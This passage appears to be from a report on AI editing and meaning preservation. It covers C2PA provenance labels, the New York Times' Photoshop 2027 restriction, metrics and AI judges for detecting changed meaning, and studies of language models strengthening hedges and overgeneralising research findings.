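The C2PA standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, can record much more. Software that supports it attaches a signed record to the file, and the record can list each editing action by type. The standard has a general "edited" action for editorial changes and an "enhanced" action for non-editorial ones such as noise reduction and sharpening. Converting a file to another format also counts as non-editorial. Cropping has its own action, which the standard describes as cutting away editorial content.

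C2PA records can also describe how a picture was made, using a term from a vocabulary kept by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. The vocabulary has separate terms for pictures captured by a camera, created by generative AI, edited by generative AI, and edited by a person with non-generative tools. Another term covers minor corrections by an algorithm.

These vocabularies are more informative than a single AI mark, but they classify operations rather than their effects on the picture. The software chooses the term based on the feature the user ran, and nobody has to compare the pictures before and after. If a generative sharpening tool gives a blurred bystander a new face, the software might record it as an enhancement. The term "edited" covers both removing a sweet wrapper and removing a weapon. A photo editor could use the record to decide which pictures to examine, but would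 still have to look at the original.

### Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times

This became a practical problem for photographers in November 2026. Adobe released Photoshop 2027 (version 28.0), and The New York Times emailed its contributing photographers to tell them not to use it on assignments for now. According to Brinsa, the email came from Meaghan Looram, the paper's director of photography, and Josh Haner, a deputy in the photo department. The Verge, a technology news site, reported the email on 24 November, and a Times spokesperson confirmed it.

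The email gave two reasons, which Slashdot's *NYT Warns Photographers Not To Update Photoshop Over AI Features* (2026) quotes from The Verge. The new features use AI "in ways that may not be apparent to users", which could put invented content into a news picture. They can also lead to metadata that identifies photographs as AI-generated, so a picture with nothing wrong with it could be marked as AI.

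*AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026) explains that The Verge's report didn't identify the features, and that Adobe hadn't answered The Verge's questions when the report was published. The new version adds generative upscaling and editing by text prompt, and its Remove tool now takes out an object's shadow and reflection along with the object. The Times says that it doesn't retouch or digitally manipulate photographs and makes only minimal adjustments to colour, so it has little use for any of these.

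According to an Adobe help page, the app automatically attaches C2PA metadata when someone uses a "qualifying" generative tool, and the user can't turn this off. The metadata may include the app, the AI model, the time, and whether generative AI made the whole picture or modified an existing one. Traditional AI features don't trigger the marking. Adobe says it is responding to both the EU's AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act, so it couldn't have designed the marking around the European exemption alone.

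Suppose a photographer uses a qualifying generative tool to remove a speck of lens dust from a picture. The guidelines exempt dust removal, and every newsroom code that mentions dust allows it. According to Adobe's description, the file would still carry a mark indicating that generative AI modified the picture. If the photographer used the same tool to remove a police officer, the file could carry the same mark, and someone who read only the metadata couldn't tell the two edits apart.

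*Photoshop 2027* (Januschewsky, 2026) gives a case between these two, in which a photographer removes a drinks can from the pavement. World Press Photo would exclude the picture because the can was there. Under the EU guidelines, the provider would have to mark it only if removing the can changed the picture's meaning, which it usually wouldn't. Adobe's mark would depend on which tool the photographer had used, even though the can would be gone either way. A moderator on Adobe's forum advised users of Lightroom, another of its photo editors, to do minor retouching with the non-generative Heal tool to avoid the mark.

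Januschewsky argues that a tool is unfit for professionals if it doesn't show when it is generating content. That seems right for news photographers, who can lose their jobs over a single altered picture. An on-screen warning before each generative edit would help them more than metadata they discover after sending the file.

Going back to the previous version solves only part of the problem. Adobe began adding the metadata across its apps in August 2026, according to its *Generative AI content transparency*, and Januschewsky notes that Photoshop 2026 also marks files automatically. But the older version lacks the new tools, so photographers have fewer chances to use generative AI by accident. The Times can also check a version number far more easily than every edit, so the ban is a sensible process rule while Adobe's list of qualifying tools remains unclear.

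Neither the ban nor the mark would stop a photographer who wanted to mislead readers. Time's cover artist darkened O.J. Simpson's face in 1994 without generative AI. Someone could do the same in Photoshop 2027 with ordinary brightness controls, and by Adobe's account the file would carry no automatic AI mark.

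## Scoring meaning preservation in text

Researchers have developed many metrics that a provider could use to check automatically whether an edit changed the meaning. Most take the original and edited versions and return a number or a verdict.

The drug sentence is a good first test. A useful score should mark Edit B ("In some patients, stroke risk may be lowered by the medicine") as preserving the meaning and Edit A ("The drug reduces the risk of stroke in patients") as changing it, or at least place Edit B closer to the original.

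### Counting words

Word edit distance is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Turning the original into Edit A takes three steps: deleting "may", replacing "reduce" with "reduces", and deleting "some". Edit B has 11 words, like the original, but none is in its old position. Keeping a shared word such as "risk" would mean inserting and deleting other words around it, which wouldn't reduce the total below the 11 steps needed to replace every word. The distance is therefore 3 for the edit that changed the meaning and 11 for the edit that kept it.

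Some versions of the score penalize changes in word order less. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) mentions one that counts a moved block as a single step and another that ignores position. Ignoring position improves Edit B's score a great deal, but the edit still needs four replacements, for "drug", "reduce", "of" and one "the".

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the vocabulary of the two texts. For each text, P(w) is the share of its words that are w, so "the" has a share of 2/11 in the original drug sentence. If P and Q are the shares in the two texts and M is the average of P and Q, the divergence is:

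JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(w) log₂[P(w) / M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂[Q(w) / M(w)]

The divergence is 0 if both texts use the same words in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no words in common. Abdulhai and colleagues used it on the student essays about self-driving cars, where the AI revisions changed the vocabulary much more than the students' own revisions did. The measure suits that comparison because it concerns the style of whole essays. But a missing "may" hardly affects an essay's vocabulary, and word order does not affect the divergence at all.

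Reordering words can change their meaning. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) starts from "Flights from New York to Florida" and gives one version that reverses the trip and one that keeps it. The table shows three distances for those two versions and for the two edits of the drug sentence.

| Distance from the original | Edit A (meaning changed) | Edit B (meaning kept) | "Flights from Florida to New York" (changed) | "Flights to Florida from NYC" (kept) |
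|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word edits | 3 | 11 | 4 | 5 |
| Word edits, ignoring position | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.27 |

In every pair, the version that kept the meaning has the higher number, when it should have the lower one. These are deliberately hard examples. In ordinary editing, a tool that replaces more words probably changes the meaning more often, so counting replaced words can still help someone choose which edits to read first.

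PAWS is a collection of 108,463 sentence pairs that share most of their words. Zhang, Baldridge and He made them by swapping words within a sentence or by translating it into German and back, and had five people judge whether each new pair meant the same thing. Individual judgements matched the majority at least 92% of the time. BERT, then a leading language model, was trained on pairs of questions from the website Quora. It classified more than 90% of ordinary Quora pairs correctly, but only 33% of the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of those PAWS pairs were paraphrases, so a program that always answered "same meaning" would have done about as well.

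BERT's accuracy rose to 85% once its training included 12,000 PAWS pairs. A current model is unlikely to confuse the two flights, but BERT's earlier failure is still a useful warning, because the model had looked excellent until someone tested it on a kind of change that was rare in its training data.

### Comparing embeddings

An embedding can give "drug" and "medicine" similar numbers, which a word count can't do. The usual way to compare two embeddings, u and v, is cosine similarity:

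cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Two lists that point in the same direction score 1, whatever their lengths.

The formula also works on plain word counts, so a reader can check an example by hand. The original and Edit A both contain "the" twice, which contributes 4, and share six other words that contribute 1 each, so the numerator is 10. The vector lengths are √13 and √11, and the similarity is 0.84. The same calculation gives 0.67 for Edit B. An embedding model replaces the counts with learned numbers, which should narrow the gap, but the formula doesn't guarantee that Edit B will score higher.

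The similarity scale also depends on the embedding model. Wang and Spitz (2024), in *Quantifying the Risks of Tool-assisted Rephrasing to Linguistic Diversity*, ran 819 texts through eight rephrasing tools and compared each text before and after with two embedding models, SBERT and ALBERT. One tool, the language model FLAN-T5, shortened the texts by 25% on average. Its average similarity was 0.75 with SBERT and 0.965 with ALBERT. A company that required a similarity of 0.9 would therefore reject FLAN-T5's average result if it used SBERT but approve it if it used ALBERT. With ALBERT, all eight tools averaged above 0.96. The rephrasing tools are now old, but their age doesn't explain the difference between the two scales.

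Newer embedding models still give too much weight to shared words. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* with groups of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many words with the original but means something else. A model passes if it places the original and the paraphrase closer to each other than either is to the distractor. The original drug sentence, Edit B and Edit A would form such a group.

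The specialised embedding models were nearly perfect when the distractor changed a name or another entity. They did much worse when it changed only an attribute, such as colour or size, or a relation, such as who did what to whom. So an embedding would probably catch an edit that replaced Paris with Rome, but it would be less reliable at catching the loss of "some", which leaves the drug, the disease and the patients in place. The test sentences weren't about certainty, so applying these results to hedges is an extrapolation.

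### BERTScore

An embedding of a whole passage can hide a change to one word. BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues designed for grading translations and image captions, therefore embeds each word separately, taking its context into account. (Strictly, it embeds tokens, which can be pieces of words.) Each word then gets paired with the most similar word in the other text. If the original has words x₁ to xₘ and the edit has words y₁ to yₙ, the score has three parts:

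Recall = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Precision = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

F = 2 × Precision × Recall / (Precision + Recall)

Recall falls when something in the original has no counterpart in the edit, and precision falls when the edit contains something new. The F score combines the two.

The weak point is the averaging. Suppose, using invented but plausible similarities, that nine of the original's 11 words have perfect matches in Edit A, while "may" and "some" have only poor matches of 0.5. Recall is then 0.91, precision is 1 and F is 0.95. If every word in Edit B has a good match of 0.9, its F is 0.9, so Edit A scores higher. In a 200-word passage, losing the same two words would lower recall by only 0.005.

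BERTScore has an option to give rare words more weight. That often makes sense, since "stroke" reveals more about a sentence's topic than "the" does. But "may" and "some" are also common, so the option would make their loss even harder to detect.

The same paper tested BERTScore on PAWS pairs by estimating how often a true paraphrase gets a higher score than a false one. Guessing gives 0.5. BLEU, an older score that counts matching runs of words, fell from 0.71 on ordinary question pairs to 0.53 on PAWS. BERTScore fell less, from 0.76 to 0.685, but it still scored the false paraphrase higher in nearly a third of PAWS comparisons.

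### A score trained on translations

Some metrics are trained on human ratings instead of using a fixed formula. One is xCOMET, a neural network trained on ratings of translations. It returns a score, normally between 0 and 1, and marks the words it classifies as errors.

Kopanov and Atanasova (2026), in *Distinguishing Lexical Deviation from Semantic Resilience in LLM-Based Round-Trip Translation*, used xCOMET to study how text changes when it is translated into another language and back, a common way to paraphrase automatically. They sent 200 AI-written passages through Bulgarian, Russian and Chinese, in various combinations, up to ten times. They then read 54 of the results against the originals to check whether the scores made sense.

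The scores did not distinguish a harmless version of one news passage from two that changed its meaning. The harmless version was almost word for word the same as the original but scored 0.012, largely because xCOMET had marked formatting symbols and proper nouns as errors. A second translator's version also scored 0.012, although it reversed a claim by changing "underestimate" to "overestimate". A third version turned a system that regulates the global climate into "a crucial global air-conditioning system" and scored −0.014. In fiction, xCOMET also marked down fair synonyms, such as "slicing through" for "hacked through".

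Legal text had the opposite problem, with passages scoring high even when their meaning had changed. One clause scored 0.817 even though "affiliates" had become "subsidiaries" throughout. A subsidiary is only one kind of affiliate, so a contract that protects affiliates from liability would now protect fewer companies. Of 13 legal passages that scored above 0.72, 10 contained a substitution with legal consequences. One of them scored 0.895 after losing the words "including but not limited to", which can turn a list of examples into a complete list.

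Kopanov and Atanasova had no independent annotators and only 54 pairs, so the exact proportions aren't very reliable. But anyone reading the substitutions can see that they matter. Cosine similarity wouldn't have helped, because the average for every translator and route was above 0.85, even where the text had become nonsense.

Average xCOMET scores over many passages ranked the four translators in the same order as the reading by hand, so xCOMET can help a company choose between two tools. It is unreliable for judging a single edit. It penalizes harmless rewording, so it might well score Edit A higher than Edit B.

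### Scores for the amount of AI editing

Other scores estimate how much AI edited a text, and people can easily mistake them for scores of meaning. The best known is EditLens, a detector from Pangram Labs. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) started with human texts that AI models had edited under instructions ranging from fixing mistakes to complete rewrites. They measured the difference between each original and its edited version, then trained EditLens to predict that difference from the edited version alone.

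EditLens works without the original text, which is useful for a teacher, who normally has only the finished essay. But without the original, it can't measure whether an edit preserved meaning. Edit A, for example, is an ordinary sentence that a person could have written, and nothing in it shows that "may" used to be there.

A detector can pick up AI style. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found "notably" 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times as often. It treats EditLens scores below 0.16 as human writing, scores above 0.63 as AI-generated, and those in between as edited. These ranges don't correspond to acceptable or unacceptable changes of meaning.

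One of the two measures that Thai and colleagues used for training is the share of short phrases in the edited text whose embeddings are similar to that of some phrase in the original. They point out that simply deleting text still gives a perfect score of 1. A tool that only cut hedges and exceptions would therefore appear to have changed nothing.

The other measure was 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. Thai and colleagues used it to measure how much AI had edited a text, and it agreed moderately well with three people who judged which of two versions contained more AI editing (0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement). Abdulhai and colleagues used the same kind of distance to measure how much the meaning had changed. Both uses can be right on average, because heavier editing creates more chances to change the meaning. For a particular essay, though, a large distance could come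 from a faithful rewrite or from a reversed conclusion, so the reversed conclusions that Abdulhai and colleagues quote are better evidence of changed meaning than the distances.

*MixDetect* gives each word its own editing score, and its overall results correlate closely with those of EditLens (0.91 to 0.94). The word scores could tell an editor which passages to compare with the original, but deleted words get no score because they don't appear in the edited text.

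### Entailment models

The two-way entailment test can also run automatically. An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second. A checker runs it in both directions and keeps the lower result:

Score = min[p(original entails edit), p(edit entails original)]

Edit A more or less entails the original, so a good model might give 0.95 in that direction and 0.05 in the other. Averaging the two would give 0.5, which could look acceptable, but taking the minimum gives 0.05. Edit B should score high in both directions, so this is the first score here designed to rank the two edits correctly.

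How well an entailment model detects changes in meaning depends on its training. A model trained mostly on paraphrases that share many words may learn to rely on word overlap, as BERT did. To counter this, *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) collects paraphrases that share as few words as possible and makes inference part of the task. PAWS contains pairs that share nearly all their words but differ in meaning. An entailment model for checking AI edits needs training on both kinds of pairs.

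Hedges are hard for these models because their training labels come from people, who disagree about how much certainty a given hedge removes. Long texts are also hard, because one strengthened claim in a two-page report may barely affect the probability for the whole text. Checking each sentence against the other version and reporting the lowest score works better. But a sentence such as "It also helped the others" can't be checked alone, because its meaning depends on what "it" and "the others" refer to.

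An entailment model also inherits the test's gaps on tone and speech acts.

### Asking questions of both versions

A checker can also ask the same questions of both versions and compare the answers. One program writes questions about the original. Another answers each question twice, first using only the original and then using only the edit. The score is the share of questions with matching answers. The first program should also write questions about the edit, because questions about the original alone won't reveal a claim that the edit added.

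For the lease sentence "The landlord shall repair the roof by 1 May", the questions might be who must repair the roof and by when. If the sentence is edited to "The roof shall be repaired by 1 May", the second question has the same answer but the first has none, so the score is 50%. The tenant can see from the failed question exactly what is missing, which none of the similarity scores can show.

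Comparing answers misses any change in meaning that the questions don't cover. "What might the drug reduce?" gets the answer "the risk of stroke" from the original and both edits. "In which patients?" gets "some patients" from the original and Edit B, but "patients" from Edit A, which a lenient program could count as a match. Only a question about how certain the benefit is would reveal the missing "may", and a program that generates questions about names, dates and events may never produce one.

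People can fix this by writing the questions themselves for a stated purpose. A hospital, for example, could ask about the dose, the patients and the strength of the evidence every time. This takes more work than computing a similarity score, but it forces the hospital to decide in advance which differences matter.

### AI judges and the Semantic Audit

An AI judge is the most flexible of these methods. It can assess facts, certainty and tone together, take the text's purpose into account and give a reason for its verdict. But it has no formula to inspect, so the only way to find which kinds of changes it misjudges is to test it on edits where the right answer is known.

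Kaliutau's Semantic Audit of November 2026 tested whether an AI judge would give the same verdict on a changed sentence if the surrounding text also changed. Kaliutau took 80 AI-written passages of 47 to 262 words and planted one change in each. Forty of the changes altered a claim's certainty, 29 altered a frequency or quantity, and 11 altered a claim's precision. All 80 edited passages should have failed a check for preserved meaning.

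Four AI judges assessed each passage in three conditions:

- Bare edit: the original passage with only the planted change.
- Full rewrite: the same edited sentence, word for word, with the rest of the passage reworded by the language model Gemma 4 31B.
- Rewrite with checklist: the same rewrite, but with extra instructions for the judge.

The judge uses a checklist to compare factual claims, qualifications, negations, frequency, scope, causes, and whether something is possible or necessary. The judge must reject a version that adds or drops a claim or changes a claim's certainty, "even if the overall topic and gist match". Poetic wording alone doesn't count as a factual difference.

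Each time, the judge also saw two controls. One differed from the original only in a heading and should have been approved, while the other contradicted the original. The judges approved 909 of the 924 versions with a different heading and rejected every version that contradicted the original, so they understood the basic task.

The first three columns of numbers show how many planted changes each judge wrongly approved. The last two columns are in percentage points and include only passages with a usable verdict in both conditions.

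| Judge | Bare edit | Full rewrite | Rewrite with checklist | Rise after rewriting | Fall with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 | 35.1 | 54.5 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 | 23.3 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 | 60.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 | 34.2 | 34.2 |

The contrast was most striking for GLM, which caught every planted change in the bare edits but approved almost a quarter of them once the surrounding prose was different. Testing it only on small edits would have made it look flawless. GLM probably missed changes in the full rewrites because a bare edit contains one difference from the original, while a full rewrite contains dozens, most of which are supposed to be harmless.

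Chance is very unlikely to explain the results, even for GLM, which had the weakest result of the four. GLM gave usable verdicts on 73 passages in both of the first two conditions. Seventeen of them went from rejected to approved after rewriting, and none went the other way. If rewriting made no difference, each switch would be equally likely to go in either direction, and the probability of all 17 going the same way would be 2 × (½)¹⁷, or about 1 in 65,000.

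The judges' explanations suggest two kinds of failure. Qwen's explanations contained both the old and the new wording in 13 of its 27 false approvals, so it had often detected the change and apparently treated it as acceptable. Gemma's explanations for its 61 false approvals never contained both. Gemma may have missed the changes, though a judge can detect a change without mentioning it. Clearer instructions should help a judge that is too lenient more than one that misses changes. Consistent with this, Qwen made no false approvals with the checklist, while Gemma still made 19.

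Thirty-six of the 960 planned calls produced no usable verdict. Even if all 36 had gone against the findings, rewriting would still have increased false approvals for all four judges, and the checklist would still have reduced them. But only three of the eight comparisons met the standards for completeness and controls that Kaliutau set beforehand, so the direction of the effects is more certain than their size.

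The design has other limits. A single annotator chose the planted changes, so nobody checked whether other readers would find each one important. A single model did all the rewriting and was also one of the judges, although DeepSeek approved nearly as many of the rewrites as Gemma did.

A review of 24 rewrites found that Gemma may have accidentally introduced further changes in meaning in 20 of them. This makes the checklist result harder to interpret, because a judge with the checklist may have rejected some passages for these accidental changes and still missed the planted one. The false approvals are still errors, since a passage with two changes deserves rejection even more than a passage with one.

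The controls were also too easy to show whether a judge had become too strict. They included no faithful paraphrases, so a judge could have rejected every reworded passage and still got a perfect result. GLM showed a slight sign of becoming too strict, rejecting 4 of 78 heading versions without the checklist and 8 of 77 with it.

Every passage contained a planted change, and most real edits probably don't contain one as clear, so the percentages don't estimate how often AI judges go wrong in everyday use. The four judges are also fairly small or fast models, and the strongest current models may do better. Anyone who uses a judge to estimate how often a tool changes meaning has to correct for the judge's errors.

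Still, the checklist adds only a few lines of text and removed most of the false approvals, so it makes sense to include it whenever an AI judge checks for changes of meaning. When the exact claim matters, Kaliutau also suggests showing a person the original phrase next to the edited sentence.

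## What AI rewriting does to certainty, scope and stance

Scores and AI judges are unreliable on a single sentence, but over hundreds of texts they can show in which direction AI tools tend to shift meaning. Researchers have measured the effect of AI rewriting on how sure a text sounds, how broadly it generalises and which side it takes. Many of the experiments used small or older models, so the results may not hold for the strongest ones.

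### How often certainty changes

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, gave five language models 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, one sentence at a time. The models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the findings as if for The New York Times and simplified the radiology sentences for patients. The prompts were short, like those an ordinary user might type.

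Certainty distortion is a change in how sure a text sounds when the rewrite was supposed to preserve its meaning. If c(x) is the certainty of the original on a scale from 0 to 1, and c(y) is the certainty of the rewrite, the change is:

δ = c(y) − c(x)

The distortion rate is the share of rewrites for which δ isn't 0. It therefore doesn't show how large the changes are or whether they weaken or strengthen the claims, although the study also reports the two directions separately.

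Nobody can read c directly off a sentence. Belem and colleagues tried older models that rate one text at a time, but the scores were too close to the top of the scale to show much difference. One model gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something, and 0.999 when the findings "strongly support" it. So they had an AI judge, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two versions side by side without being told which was the original. It chose one of five answers, from "clearly A" to "clearly B", and then repeated the comparison with the order reversed. If the two answers favored different versions, the researchers counted the pair as a tie.

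To check the judge, 129 people compared the certainty of texts from a set of 240 pairs. Their agreement was only about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judge still matched the average human answer better than a typical participant did, with a rank correlation of 0.47 against 0.34. The judge is therefore a reasonable substitute for one reader, but readers disagree so much that its rating of any one sentence is weak evidence.

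The table gives the percentage of rewrites that changed the certainty of the original.

| Model | Findings, paraphrased | Findings, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 37.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 46.7 |
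| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 49.4 |

News rewriting was the worst task for every model. Claude and Gemini tended to write like science journalists, replacing the original hedged wording with openings such as "Scientists have" and verbs such as "discovered". Simplifying was the safest task for four of the five models, which is surprising because hedges are easy to cut when shortening a sentence.

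Some of the changes would matter to a patient. A radiologist wrote that the outline of the heart "appears top normal in size", and a model rewrote this as "The heart is a normal size." The rewrite drops "appears" and also "top", which to another doctor means that the heart is at the upper limit of normal.

Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised and lowered it about equally often in the scientific findings, and Llama lowered it more often than it raised it in the radiology sentences. Mistakes by the judge could inflate the overall rates, because every false alarm counts as distortion, but random mistakes wouldn't make one direction more common than the other.

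Tentative sentences have more room to gain certainty than to lose it, so a dataset full of them would produce a tilt toward certainty by itself. Belem and colleagues checked this by comparing equal numbers of the least and most certain sentences. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50 to 75% of the least certain findings and lowered it for 20 to 50% of the most certain ones, so the lack of room explains only part of the tilt.

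### What a careful person would score

A distortion rate of 48% is hard to interpret without knowing the rate for a careful person rewriting the same sentences, which is unlikely to be zero. Three of the researchers labelled pairs of sentences, including some designed to be equally certain. Their agreement was about 0.74 for pairs with a deliberate change in certainty, but only 0.22 for pairs designed to be equal. If specialists can't agree on whether two sentences are equally certain, even an excellent paraphrase will sometimes be counted as distorted.

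For the nearest human comparison, Belem and colleagues ran the same judge on journalists' published sentences about the same findings. Of these, 23.9% differed in certainty from the original, compared with 44 to 75% of the models' news rewrites. They warn that this isn't a controlled comparison, since a journalist may have had other information and other aims.

The comparison probably also makes the journalists look more faithful to the findings than they are. The dataset includes ratings of how closely each news sentence matches the information in the finding, and the experiment used only pairs with high ratings. This would have removed many of the loosest news sentences before the judge saw them, but nobody filtered the models' output this way.

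A fair test would pay copy editors to paraphrase the same 397 findings with the same instructions, and mix their versions in with the models'. Without that test, my guess at the editors' score would be worthless. If they scored 10%, the models' rates would be a serious failing, but if they scored 35%, GPT-5.4 nano would be doing about as well as a professional. It would not be very surprising if editors also strengthened claims more often than they weakened them, since press releases and news stories often strengthen scientific claims.

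### Larger models and stricter prompts

The five models in the table are mostly small and cheap. Belem and colleagues also tested three larger models on the news task and the radiology paraphrases. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 55.7% of its news rewrites, well below Haiku's 74.8%. The rate was 69.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, slightly lower than for the smaller Gemini, and 46.1% for GPT-5.4, slightly higher than for nano. On the radiology sentences, the larger models' rates ranged from 18.6% to 27.4%.

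By contrast, most of GPT-5.4's changes lowered certainty. It raised the certainty of 15.1% of the findings it rewrote as news, which means it lowered the certainty of about 31%. In those cases, a reader who mentally added a "maybe" to each claim to correct for AI exaggeration would end up further from the original finding.

This experiment didn't include the stronger models that have come out since. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) lists GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 among the releases of June and July 2026. The Claude results give some reason to expect larger models to do better, but the GPT results don't.

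Belem and colleagues reduced distortion somewhat by adding three instructions to the prompt, one after another: preserve the meaning, don't add unsupported content, and preserve the certainty. With all three, the average distortion rate fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases of findings and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The last instruction also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common. That would help someone who wants a fair overall impression from hundreds of rewrites, but it does little for the author of a single sentence, who still has about a 40% chance of getting back a different degree of certainty.

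### Broader claims in research summaries

A claim can keep its "may" and still become too broad. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, studied this with 4,900 summaries that ten models made of 200 scientific abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it did at least one of three things:

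- It described a whole category without saying how many members it covered, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It reported a result in the present tense, which extends it beyond the people in the study.
- It recommended an action.

A summary overgeneralised if it contained such a conclusion and the original didn't. In one original, the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The abstract also reported no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, leaving out the doses, the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week period.

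The next table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts had a generalised conclusion, and how many of the newer models' summaries of them did. The accuracy prompt included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 (no prompt) | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested |
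| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy backfired in every model that received the prompt except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee can only speculate about why. Naming the property to preserve may work better than a general warning about errors. Belem and colleagues did this in their instruction about certainty, as did Kaliutau in a checklist for AI judges.

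Peters and Chin-Yee report that summaries by the Claude models didn't differ significantly from the originals, and they suggest using Claude for summarising. The evidence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is thin. It produced 40 generalised summaries and ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41, but the difference from the originals fell just short of statistical significance for Claude (p = 0.064) and just reached it for ChatGPT (p = 0.047). Both models produced about twice as many generalised conclusions as the abstracts contained.

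The study's most quoted numbers are also easy to misread because they are odds ratios. Llama's summaries were "39 times" more likely to generalise by that measure, but 89 summaries generalised compared with 20 abstracts, which is only about four and a half times as many.

Unlike the work on certainty, this study has a good human comparison. Peters and Chin-Yee took 100 articles that experts had summarised for doctors in NEJM Journal Watch, and compared those summaries with ones by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The experts' summaries didn't generalise significantly more than the articles did. The odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times higher for the AI summaries than for the experts'. However, the experts were writing for other experts, and a university press office might well generalise more.

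The count's main weakness is that it includes some very mild changes. One original found that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. The rewrite fails the two-way entailment test because a result from one trial may not hold elsewhere, but many readers would take both sentences to describe the same trial. The study didn't assess whether the broader claims were justified, so its percentages don't measure how often summaries are dangerously misleading.

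The harm a broad claim does also depends on who reads it. In a follow-up study, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) compared how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret unquantified statements such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", and found that their interpretations differ. A scientist may therefore approve a summary that misleads patients.

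The newest models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested date from early 2025. The closest newer evidence comes from Belem and colleagues, who had their five main models summarise 500 academic abstracts. Between 15 and 25% of the matched claims changed in certainty, and claims became more certain 3 to 11 times as often as they became less certain. These results suggest that the problem persists, but they measure certainty, not scope, and Belem and colleagues haven't yet checked their method for whole documents against human readers.

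The two studies had conflicting results on whether lowering temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, helps preserve meaning. Peters and Chin-Yee found that setting it to 0 cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%, and they recommend it for important work. Belem and colleagues found that removing the randomness increased certainty distortion in every model. Both results may be right, since the tasks and models were different, but users can't rely on the setting to preserve meaning.

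### Essays written with AI

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They let 55 participants, chosen at random, use GPT-4o mini however they liked, while the other 45 wrote without AI. According to participants' own reports and the chat records, 28 of the 55 had the model write less than 40% of the text, if any. The other 27 relied on it heavily.

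An AI judge then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without AI. This is a relative increase, so a share of 20% would rise to about 34%. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied as everyone else.

The study assigned access to the model at random, but participants chose how much to use it. Those without a firm opinion about money and happiness may have been the most willing to let the model write their essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. The model could also have changed some people's minds by showing them both sides, in which case a neutral essay would accurately reflect their new views.

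Comparing all 55 people who had access to AI with all 45 who didn't would remove the first problem. But if the light users wrote much like the group without AI, as their ratings and embeddings suggest, the average effect across the 55 would be about half as large, and a study of 100 people could easily miss it. Recording everyone's opinion beforehand and comparing it with the essay would be more informative.

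This objection is weaker against the finding about voice. If a model wrote most of someone's essay and they say it doesn't sound like them, there is little reason to doubt them.

### Essays that AI edited afterwards

Abdulhai and colleagues' second study used the 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku each revised the drafts under five instructions: improve the essay generally, make minimal edits, fix only the grammar, complete the essay, or expand it. Because the researchers chose the instructions, no student could bias the result by choosing to rely on AI. The students had also revised the same drafts themselves, so this study has the human comparison that the certainty study lacks.

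In the embeddings, the students' revisions were small and went in various directions. The models' revisions were larger and mostly went in the same direction, even when they were asked to make minimal edits. Under that instruction, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56% and used 40 to 87% more adjectives. When the students revised their own work, the share of any type of word usually changed by less than 5%.

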